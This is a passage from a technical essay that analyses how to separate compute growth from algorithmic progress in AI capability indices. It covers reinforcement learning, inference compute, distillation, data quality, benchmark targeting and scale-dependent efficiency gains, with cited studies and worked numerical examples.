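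Ho and Berg's figure may be too low because later GPT models had better pre-training recipes as well as more compute. This makes the fitted curve rise too steeply with compute, so it underestimates how much pre-training would be needed to match a reasoning model's score. The figure may also be too high because roughly half of the gain for Claude came from letting the model think longer when answering, which is not a training improvement in the same sense.

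The ECI gives a rough check across more than a few benchmarks. On the September scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 7.5 points above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 was 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3. At 8 points per OOM, these gaps correspond to factors of about 9 and 7. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 was 13 points, or a factor of about 46. DeepSeek's gap is probably too small, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

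A tenfold gain from a single change is large but has precedent. Ho's essay cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues that roughly estimated the gains from individual post-training techniques, usually at between 5- and 30-fold. Multiplying these figures would overstate the combined gain if several techniques fix the same weaknesses. Ho and Berg also point out that earlier techniques often helped with only a narrow range of tasks, whereas reasoning brought some improvement on about 90% of the benchmarks they examined.

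Post-training helps most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically, and little or not at all in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. A capability index with many mathematics and coding benchmarks will therefore show a larger gain from post-training, and a larger residual, than one with more writing tasks.

### Was the speed-up algorithmic or a one-off?

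People disagree about why the index has risen faster since 2024. One view is that algorithmic progress sped up. Training compute at the capability frontier did not accelerate in 2024 and 2025, and probably slowed, so something else must explain the index's faster growth. Ho's essay similarly argues that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests better data as a likely reason.

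The other view is that much of the speed-up came from expanding a new stage of training on which companies had initially spent very little. In a comment on a forum post, Popst says the acceleration may be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low baselines. Popst adds that the acceleration can't be explained by AI systems speeding up AI research, because the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help.

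Both sides can accept the same compute figures and still explain the capability gain differently. In the invented example, total training compute grows only 2.5-fold while post-training compute grows 100-fold. Someone looking at the total sees modest growth and concludes that the methods improved, while someone looking at post-training sees a large increase in compute that can happen only once.

The dispute would be easier to settle if outsiders knew what an unchanged method could achieve with more compute. If o1's recipe would have matched o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning, then compute explains the difference between them. OpenAI's chart at the launch of o3 is some evidence that it would have. The chart plots scores on a mathematics competition against what is probably reinforcement-learning compute. The scores of both o1 and o3 rise steadily along that axis, starting at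 about 25% for a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. But this is one benchmark, in the subject that suits reinforcement learning best, and the chart doesn't show what else OpenAI changed.

The curve found by Khatri and colleagues also fits the one-off explanation. If B is 1, a run with a tenth of C_mid achieves 9% of the possible gain. Ten times more compute brings it to 50%, and another tenfold increase to 91%, but the next adds only 8 percentage points. However, the curve applies to a fixed base model and a fixed set of training problems. A company that gives its model harder problems, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, may be able to start a new curve with more room to improve.

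#### Evidence from the timing

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had changed pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models. It found an acceleration in three of four measures (the ECI, METR's task-length measure and a combined mathematics index). Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, and they showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast.

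The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the speed-up depends on what developers train for, although there was little WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

The evidence does not justify attributing all of this speedup to reinforcement learning. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data about as well as the two straight lines. Models also began writing out long reasoning and using more compute per answer during the same months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. The exact date is doubtful because so few models set records, but it allows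 for other causes.

### When post-training becomes a large share

A new stage of training can grow a hundredfold in a year only while it is small. Suppose that, after the first year of the invented example, the company increases its total training compute 5-fold each year, the most it can, and still increases pre-training 1.5-fold. If all the remaining compute goes to post-training, its growth falls from 100-fold in the first year to about 10-fold in the second and 6-fold in the third.

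The two explanations predict different rises in the index after the first year. If the first year's 8-fold residual was a real improvement in methods that continues at the same pace, 5-fold growth in total compute makes effective compute grow 40-fold in the second year. At 8 points per order of magnitude, the index would rise by about 13 points, more than the first year's 10.4. If the separate-term formula with s = 4.4 is right instead, the slower growth of post-training would reduce the rise to about 6 points in the second year and 5 in the third.

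The two conventions also give increasingly different residuals. In the second year, subtracting only pre-training compute still removes a factor of 1.5, while subtracting all training compute removes a factor of 5. If effective compute again grew 20-fold, the residuals would be about 13 and 4. A published estimate with no stated convention will therefore become harder to interpret as post-training grows.

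Josh You of Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning might reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, after which its compute would grow only about 4-fold a year and progress might slow. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly argued that progress had been unusually fast while reinforcement learning used little compute, and that a slower period was beginning.

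The index shows no such slowdown so far. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 was above it in November.

This counts against the simplest version of the one-off explanation, in which the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would have run out by now. It does not rule out a slower decline. Companies may have started larger pre-training runs in 2026 that made up for slower growth in post-training, or reinforcement learning may still have been a small part of their total compute.

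Studies also disagree on how best to divide compute between the stages. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical study of a much simpler system, found that the best share rises and then falls, with pre-training always taking the largest part.

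Cursor's 85% is far above either result, but Cursor did not have to pay for Kimi K2.5's pre-training. A company that trains its own base model has to split its compute between pre-training and post-training. If the largest developers settle on a roughly constant split, compute in both stages will grow at the same rate, and subtracting pre-training compute will again give the same residual as subtracting all training compute. Part of the algorithmic progress measured in the years before will still have been the growth of post-training.

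## Inference, distillation and better data in the residual

A model can score higher by using more compute during the test, learning from a larger model, or training on better text. None of this adds to the model's own training compute. Even with a full count of pre-training and post-training compute, these gains therefore end up in the algorithmic residual.

To see how much an uncounted input matters, we can add a term u to the index equation for the points it contributes:

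C = k × log F + b + u

An analyst who ignores u measures the residual as (growth of b + growth of u) / k. This makes the residual too high if u grows, but a constant u raises every score equally and doesn't affect it. At 8 points per OOM, the September 2026 slope for Llama 3.1, each point of yearly growth in u multiplies the residual by about 1.3.

### Compute used while answering

Reasoning models usually score better when they spend more compute on each answer, and developers often offer several settings for how long a model thinks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits the ECI to a model's highest score at any setting, to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

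Using more compute at inference can raise a model's score on the index without any more training compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute to work on several lines of reasoning at once. The two versions therefore have the same training compute, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 on the September ECI and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. At 14 points a year, the gap equals about 2.6 months of progress. At 8 points per order of magnitude of effective compute, it looks like a 2.4-fold increase.

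The 90% intervals overlap (156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for Pro), so this pair alone is weak evidence. But all five Pro versions in Epoch AI's September data score higher than their standard versions.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
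| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

The Pro versions make the trend steeper as well as higher because the gap has grown. They set 5 of the 13 records behind the trend of 14.2 points a year. Without them, 11 models would have set records, and a line through those 11 rises by 13.2 points a year. Leaving them out therefore lowers the residual by a factor of about 1.3.

This adjustment is easy but incomplete, because the standard versions may also use more compute per answer each year. A fuller adjustment would give inference compute its own slope, which prices let us roughly guess. The blog bayesiansapien (2026) lists GPT-5.5 Pro at six times the price of GPT-5.5. If price is proportional to compute, the Pro setting gains about 4 points per OOM of inference. GPT-5.4 Pro cost twelve times as much as GPT-5.4 and scored 2 points higher, which gives about 2 points per OOM. If inference compute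 per answer grew tenfold a year (an invented figure), it would account for 2 to 4 of the 14 points, and ignoring it would make the residual 1.8 to 3.2 times too high.

Prices are a poor guide to compute, and a model must be trained to use long reasoning. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day in July 2025, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher, but that gap reflects different post-training as well as longer answers.

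Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can also raise scores without any training. Ho and colleagues point out that the outside benchmark results in their data generally used different scaffolds for different models. An analyst can avoid this inconsistency by using only results from one setup with a fixed inference budget, but then has far fewer scores.

### Distillation and synthetic data

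In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. The student trains on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that actually came next. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* identifies three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. The training-compute figure for a distilled model normally covers only the student's training. The student then looks very efficient, which raises the residual.

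The article's example is DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and supposedly 3% of the training compute. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report training it on 8 V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They give no figure for BERT, but say that RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, took 1,024 V100s for a day, or about 24,600 chip-hours. DistilBERT used 2.9% of that, so the 3% probably compares it with RoBERTa and doesn't show how much compute it saved relative to BERT.

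DistilBERT also inherited some of BERT's training directly, because Sanh and colleagues started it from a copy of every other layer of BERT. When they started it from random values instead, its average test score fell by 3.7 points from 77.

#### Why a distilled model breaks the definition

The definition of effective compute assumes that a recipe's efficiency gain applies to a run of any size. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, and a student distilled from that model matches it with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, an apparent 33-fold gain. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the same recipe should then have an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would need a much better teacher, which doesn't exist. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains, distillation lets a developer reach existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't let them reach higher capabilities with the same compute.

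A student model's ability is not strictly limited by its teacher's. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, scored 131.0 on the September ECI, compared with 128.8 to 129.4 for the 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, but Phi-4 at least matched GPT-4o.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when distillation saves compute. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that ordinary training does at least as well once the student has enough data or compute. Below that point, distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training uses compute better.

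The measured gain therefore depends on how much of the teacher's compute an analyst counts toward the student. In the invented example, counting none of it gives a gain of 33. Counting all of it toward one student raises the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the gain disappears. If ten students share the teacher's compute equally, each one's total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain is about 8.

#### Putting distilled models back

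Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, a sixfold yearly gain. Including those models also let them use a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to estimate the index slope. The average slope fell slightly, from 0.168 to 0.1625, and the residual fell to about fivefold a year.

The difference between 5 and 6 is small compared with the uncertainty. The paper estimates that b rises by 0.3 a year, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.5, which at this slope corresponds to a residual from 1 to about 22.

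Distilled models seem to have little effect on the residual, even though they look unusually efficient. Most are cheaper versions of a developer's best model, so they rarely set capability records. Including them also made little difference on the frontier in b, where efficient models should stand out. The estimate there rose from 8 to 9 with the LLaMA slope and stayed at 4 and 30 with the other two slopes.

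This does not show that distillation is unimportant, because the main sample may also include distilled models. Developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, which set a capability record, from GPT-4.5. They also expect that many recent models trained on synthetic data, but they couldn't tell how much each one used or decide how much should exclude a model. The two estimates therefore differ only in whether they include the models that researchers know or believe to be distilled.

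The bias is probably larger in studies of catch-up progress. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a company with little compute trains a model on a leader's outputs, its training compute figure omits the most compute-intensive part of the process. Analysts can report catch-up rates with and without likely distilled models, although this takes some guesswork for closed models.

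The compute used to generate synthetic data is easier to include. Epoch AI estimates that generating Phi-4's data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training it, and describes this as a relatively extreme case. The compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o is a much larger omission.

### Is most algorithmic progress better data?

In an August 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposes splitting progress into compute, algorithms and data. Millidge thinks much of what people credit to algorithms comes from training text that is cleaner and closer to the tasks people care about. Apart from reinforcement learning on checkable problems and better "mid-training" between pre-training and post-training, Millidge sees few recent algorithmic changes with a large effect, and says even those two depend heavily on data.

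The essay's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Qwen3 also had reasoning training and its largest model is a mixture of experts.

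Microsoft's Phi models, which Millidge also cites, are perhaps better evidence. Their developers focused on using carefully chosen and synthetic text. On the September ECI, phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 117.0. Llama 2-70B, which came out nine months earlier and has 18 times as many parameters, scored 113.6. The intervals overlap, but even an equal score would be a large gain for a model so much smaller.

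Developers' spending also suggests that they think better data is worth paying for. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each earn around $1 billion a year in revenue, mostly from AI developers. Experts write questions and example answers for these companies, and developers also buy practice environments such as copies of popular websites. This spending doesn't show how much of the residual better data explains. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes".

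#### Tests and replies

Millidge proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute each time, to see whether the newer recipe or the newer data helps more. Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar test, with model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and data from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers filtered it with a program that predicts which text will improve a model's performance.

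The article describes a naive interpretation of the result, in which most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data and work on the models mattered much less. One reason to be cautious is that a data filter chosen because it improves performance will tend to help most on tests like those its makers used.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives data a smaller role. It discusses nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The essay's rough guess is that this 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from code that uses the hardware better, 5 from improved learning algorithms and 8 from better data.

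Only the last two factors belong in a residual measured in FLOP, because the others only change the cost of an operation. The two together give a 40-fold gain, and data accounts for a little over half of it on a logarithmic scale. Over seven years, however, the eightfold gain from data averages only about 1.35 times a year, far below the sixfold residual in Ho and colleagues' paper. Nanochat is a small model that the essay compares with GPT-2, so its gains may be weak evidence about data for today's reasoning models.

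Anson Ho thinks data plausibly explains most of the residual. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model's recipe would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in architecture could account for so much. But Ho is not convinced that data explains all of it, since studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress.

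How researchers measure progress also affects data's apparent share. Better data probably helps more with answering questions than with predicting the next word of ordinary web text. Studies based on prediction error may therefore miss much of its effect, while a capability index will include it.

Separating data from algorithms within the residual requires experiments like the one Millidge proposed. An analyst cannot subtract spending on data without estimating how many index points that spending produces.

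### Training aimed at the benchmarks

Some gains from better data are useful well beyond the tests, but the index alone doesn't show which ones. If a company buys thousands of expert-written mathematics problems and its model's score rises, the model may have become better at the mathematics its users bring, which is a real improvement. But it may mainly have learned the style of competition questions, in which case the score overstates its ability, and so does any residual calculated from it.

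Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported in their own announcements with ten that they had not, all from 2024 or later. If companies were training for the tests they report, their models should look more capable on the reported group. They did, by an average of 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points), but the difference was not statistically significant. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced gaps at least as large about 22% of the time.

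Even a gap of that size could inflate the residual. If it were real and had built up evenly over two years, it would account for 0.06 of the 0.297 units by which b rises each year, and removing it would lower the residual from about 6 to 4.

The test can't detect every kind of targeting. If a company trains a model heavily on mathematics, the model may also improve on unreported mathematics benchmarks. The test would then show no gap between reported and unreported benchmarks, even if the model had improved little in other areas. Progress has not sped up on WeirdML, a benchmark that developers have not focused on, and this suggests the problem may be real.

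Anson Ho thinks that benchmark-focused training should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. An analyst could check this by repeating the calculation with benchmarks too new for developers to have trained for, or with kinds of work that developers have had little reason to target. A much smaller residual on those tests would suggest that the gains are narrow.

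### Experiments and data generation

Companies also use a lot of compute on work outside final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds this pattern at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often than in final runs.

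Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that regulators should count all the compute a developer used on a model's project, including teacher models, data creation and abandoned versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends a narrower count that leaves out abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues worry that narrow rules would let developers understate the resources used to build a capable model. They point out that DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for V3 left out the R1 model, whose outputs helped train V3.

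Their rule is meant for laws that apply above a compute threshold, where the total amount of compute matters. The residual depends on how fast compute grew, so including experiments lowers it only if total compute grew faster than the compute used for final training runs.

The effect could be to raise or lower the residual. A rough estimate from OpenAI's budgets is that its total compute for research and training grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. Dividing the 26-fold growth in effective compute by 2.7 gives a residual of about 10, which is between the 5 from the general compute trend and the 17 from the slow growth in compute at the capability frontier.

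For the standard subtraction, though, experiment compute doesn't belong in the compute term. The index slope assumes a fixed recipe, and experiments are meant to improve it. Their effect shows up in b, and one discovery may benefit several later models. It makes more sense to treat experiment compute as an input to the residual and report its growth separately.

Generating data for a particular model is closer to training, so an analyst should add the compute used to generate it to the model's total where the figures exist. If several models use the same data, the analyst should divide that compute among them, as with a teacher's training compute.

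Counting experiments separately also shows that the residual depends partly on compute. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Companies therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and their recipes might improve more slowly if their compute stopped growing.

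## Algorithmic gains that depend on the scale of training

The subtraction assumes that a better training recipe gives the same efficiency gain in small and large runs, so that its line of scores against compute runs parallel to the old recipe's. But experiments with small language models suggest that the most important improvements of the past decade gave greater efficiency gains in larger runs. If so, some of the growth in capability required both the new recipe and the extra compute, and some of the measured residual would not have appeared if compute had stopped growing.

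### Parallel and tilted lines

If two training recipes have parallel lines when their scores are plotted against the logarithm of compute, the split between compute and algorithmic gains doesn't depend on which change comes first. Suppose a recipe gains 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a better recipe adds 4 points at every level of compute. A developer who adopts the better recipe and uses ten times as much compute gains 12 points, 8 from compute and 4 from the recipe.

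Now suppose the new line is steeper. In this invented example, the old recipe scores 130 at 10²⁵ FLOP and gains 8 points per OOM. The new one scores 132 at 10²⁵ FLOP and gains 10 points per OOM. The developer moves from the old recipe at 10²⁵ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the score again rises by 12 points, from 130 to 142.

| Order of the two changes | Points from compute | Points from the recipe |
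|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then recipe | 8 | 4 |
| Recipe first, then compute | 10 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 9 | 3 |

Two of the 12 points appear only when the developer makes both changes. In general, the growth of the index has three parts:

growth of C = (old k × growth of log F) + recipe's gain at the old compute + (growth of k × growth of log F)

In the example, the three parts are 8, 2 and 2 points. The last part is the change in slope multiplied by the change in compute, and no fact about the models determines how to divide it between the two changes.

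The residual is ambiguous in the same way. It is 12/8 − 1 = 0.5 OOMs (a factor of 3.2) with the old slope and 12/10 − 1 = 0.2 OOMs (a factor of 1.6) with the new one. Both figures are correct, but they compare the recipes at different scores. The old recipe would need 3.2 times the new model's compute to match its score of 142, while the new recipe could match the old model's score of 130 with 1.6 times less compute than the old model used.

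#### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among factors by averaging what each one adds over every possible order. Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its year, training data and compute, then changed these three factors one at a time in all six orders.

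The shares varied widely between pairs of models. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to a later model, BiT-L. Compute accounted for half of that second improvement and data for the remaining quarter.

Erdil and Besiroglu needed the averaging because accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, so the same increase in effective compute adds more accuracy at some levels than at others. Their equation still assumes that each year's progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Shapley values could also divide the joint gain from a tilted line, but they would not predict the gain when compute stays fixed. In the invented example, the recipe's average contribution is 3 points, but a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP would gain only 2.

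Image recognition also provides early evidence that efficiency gains depend on the level of performance being targeted. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that Hernandez and Brown's estimate of progress since AlexNet could change by roughly a factor of ten if the target were easier or harder. An old training recipe can reach an easy target with more compute alone, but may never reach a hard one that way.

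### Which improvements depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study of language models attributed to algorithms. Its first experiments used a model with only 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

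| Modern component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the curve applied to signals inside the model) | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of updates | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

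Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once in a "retro" Transformer, the individual results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves showed a loss of only 1.33-fold. An old component may work worse in a modern model than in the one it was designed for.

#### The two scale-dependent changes

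The researchers then trained models of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. For each design they fitted a power law:

prediction error − 1.9 = A × F^(−α)

The 1.9 is the error assumed to remain in even the best model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error falls as training compute, F, grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

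If two designs have the same α, the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. The two Transformers have nearly the same α, but the LSTM's is smaller. Setting the LSTM's error equal to the modern Transformer's gives an efficiency gain proportional to F^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about F^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. By 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain was about 29. (The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the two gains at 6.3 and 26.)

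The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study from DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference between the two rules from Chinchilla's equation, which they assumed to be correct, and did not train models to test it. Their formula gives a gain by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

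#### Extrapolating to 2023

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget that the paper uses for 2023, the estimated gains since 2012 are:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6-fold from changes that help equally at every scale

The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

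The measured gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP is 7.9-fold. Adding estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenization raises it to about 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year over 11 years. A company that enlarged its training runs every year therefore saw much faster algorithmic progress than a university group that could not, even if both used the same published methods.

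These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, so the 2023 budget is about five OOMs beyond the experiments. Narrowing the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% lowers the total to 485-fold, and widening it by 25% raises the total to 35,860-fold, even with the curves matched to the experiment at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The researchers also found little published work on scaling up LSTMs. Better tuning might have improved the LSTMs' exponent and reduced the gain.

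The finding that the gain grows with scale is much better supported than the 3,360-fold total, because it appears within the range of scales tested. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times as large as that total, and the difference could come from data selection, untested changes or error in either estimate.

#### The choice of reference recipe

When algorithmic gains depend on scale, measured progress can continue without any new discovery. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. It would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

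The growth rate is the same for every choice of reference recipe if the lines are parallel, but if their slopes differ, a published rate means little unless the reader knows which recipe it refers to.

The index calculation has this problem because it takes its slope from models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Suppose current training recipes gain 10 ECI points per OOM of compute, but the calculation uses Llama 3.1's slope of 8. With compute growing by 0.70 OOMs a year, the 2-point difference adds 1.4 points a year to the algorithmic residual. That makes the yearly residual about 1.5 times too high.

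### Objections and evidence from newer models

Critics of the paper object that it tested only a handful of changes, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 combine dozens of others. These include new forms of attention, much finer divisions into experts, and the Muon optimiser, which may alone contribute a factor of 2. The researchers reply that they set out to explain an estimate for 2012 to 2023, so later inventions were outside their scope. This is a fair defence of the historical result, but it also means that the 88% provides little evidence about 2023 to 2026, the years that matter most for the capability index.

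Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the share of algorithmic gains that depends on scale, partly because they treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found larger gains, about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

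In a comment on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader offers an explanation for the low figure. Mixture-of-experts models need more text per active parameter than ordinary models to make the best use of their compute, so a study that trains both on the same amount of text will underestimate the gain. The reader cites results in which models gain a factor of 3 when they activate one-eighth of their experts and a factor of 6 when they activate one-thirty-second.

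An older study, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also divided innovations by whether they depend on compute, and tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its example of a compute-dependent change was multi-query attention, which saves memory. A critic commenting on its LessWrong copy pointed out that this method is meant to make models cheaper to run, which the experiment did not measure. The results therefore support the claim that some changes help equally at every scale, but not the claim that others need large scale.

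Improvements can also lose value as compute grows. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that removing poor text helps small training runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Tests on small models would exaggerate the value of such improvements at the frontier.

#### From prediction error to capability scores

All of this evidence is about how well models predict text, whereas the ECI is based on benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since a model that almost never solves a problem gives the training system no successes to reward. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pre-training gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning. But Forethought finds no conclusive evidence that this holds for language models, and no equation that relates the gain to compute.

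The index can't settle the matter either. On the September 2026 scores, the original LLaMA family gains about 12 points per OOM of compute and Llama 3.1 gains about 8, so the lines are clearly not parallel. Extending the LLaMA line to Llama 3.1-405B's compute gives a score of about 132, but the model scored 129. This is probably because the lines bend over so large a range of compute, not because Meta's 2024 recipe was worse than its 2023 recipe at that scale. The scores can't distinguish a bend in the older line from a different slope in the newer one.

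Another measure gives some support to the parallel-shift assumption. The length of task a model can complete rises with training compute at about the same rate in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. But both families date from 2024, so the comparison can't show whether slopes have changed over the years.

### Algorithms that need compute to work

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows what an extreme form of scale dependence would do to the residual. The usual model of capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with:

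C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, they have no effect until the developer adds compute. The next table shows an invented example in arbitrary units.

| Stage | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve 100-fold | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute then grows 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

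In the alternative model, the better algorithms don't raise capability at first. The tenfold increase in compute then raises it a hundredfold. An analyst who calculates the residual as C / T would see no progress when researchers made the discovery and a tenfold gain later, when the company bought more chips. If the analyst used that gain to predict progress without new chips, the prediction would be completely wrong.

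The alternative model is meant to show that two very different situations can produce the same steady residual while compute is growing, not to describe AI exactly. Telling them apart requires experiments that hold compute fixed, because data from a period of compute growth fit both.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic reading of the experiments, based on what economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies were enlarging their runs and paying for such algorithms. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute.

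The slow gains at small scale are some evidence against this reading, because many academic researchers had small budgets throughout the period and still improved efficiency only about 1.5-fold a year. But much of their work also aimed at methods that would scale, so their results may not show what a determined search could find.

### Comparing recipes one year apart

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates the residual but argues that the effect is small if companies measure progress often. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then trains a better one in 2026 with a new recipe and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

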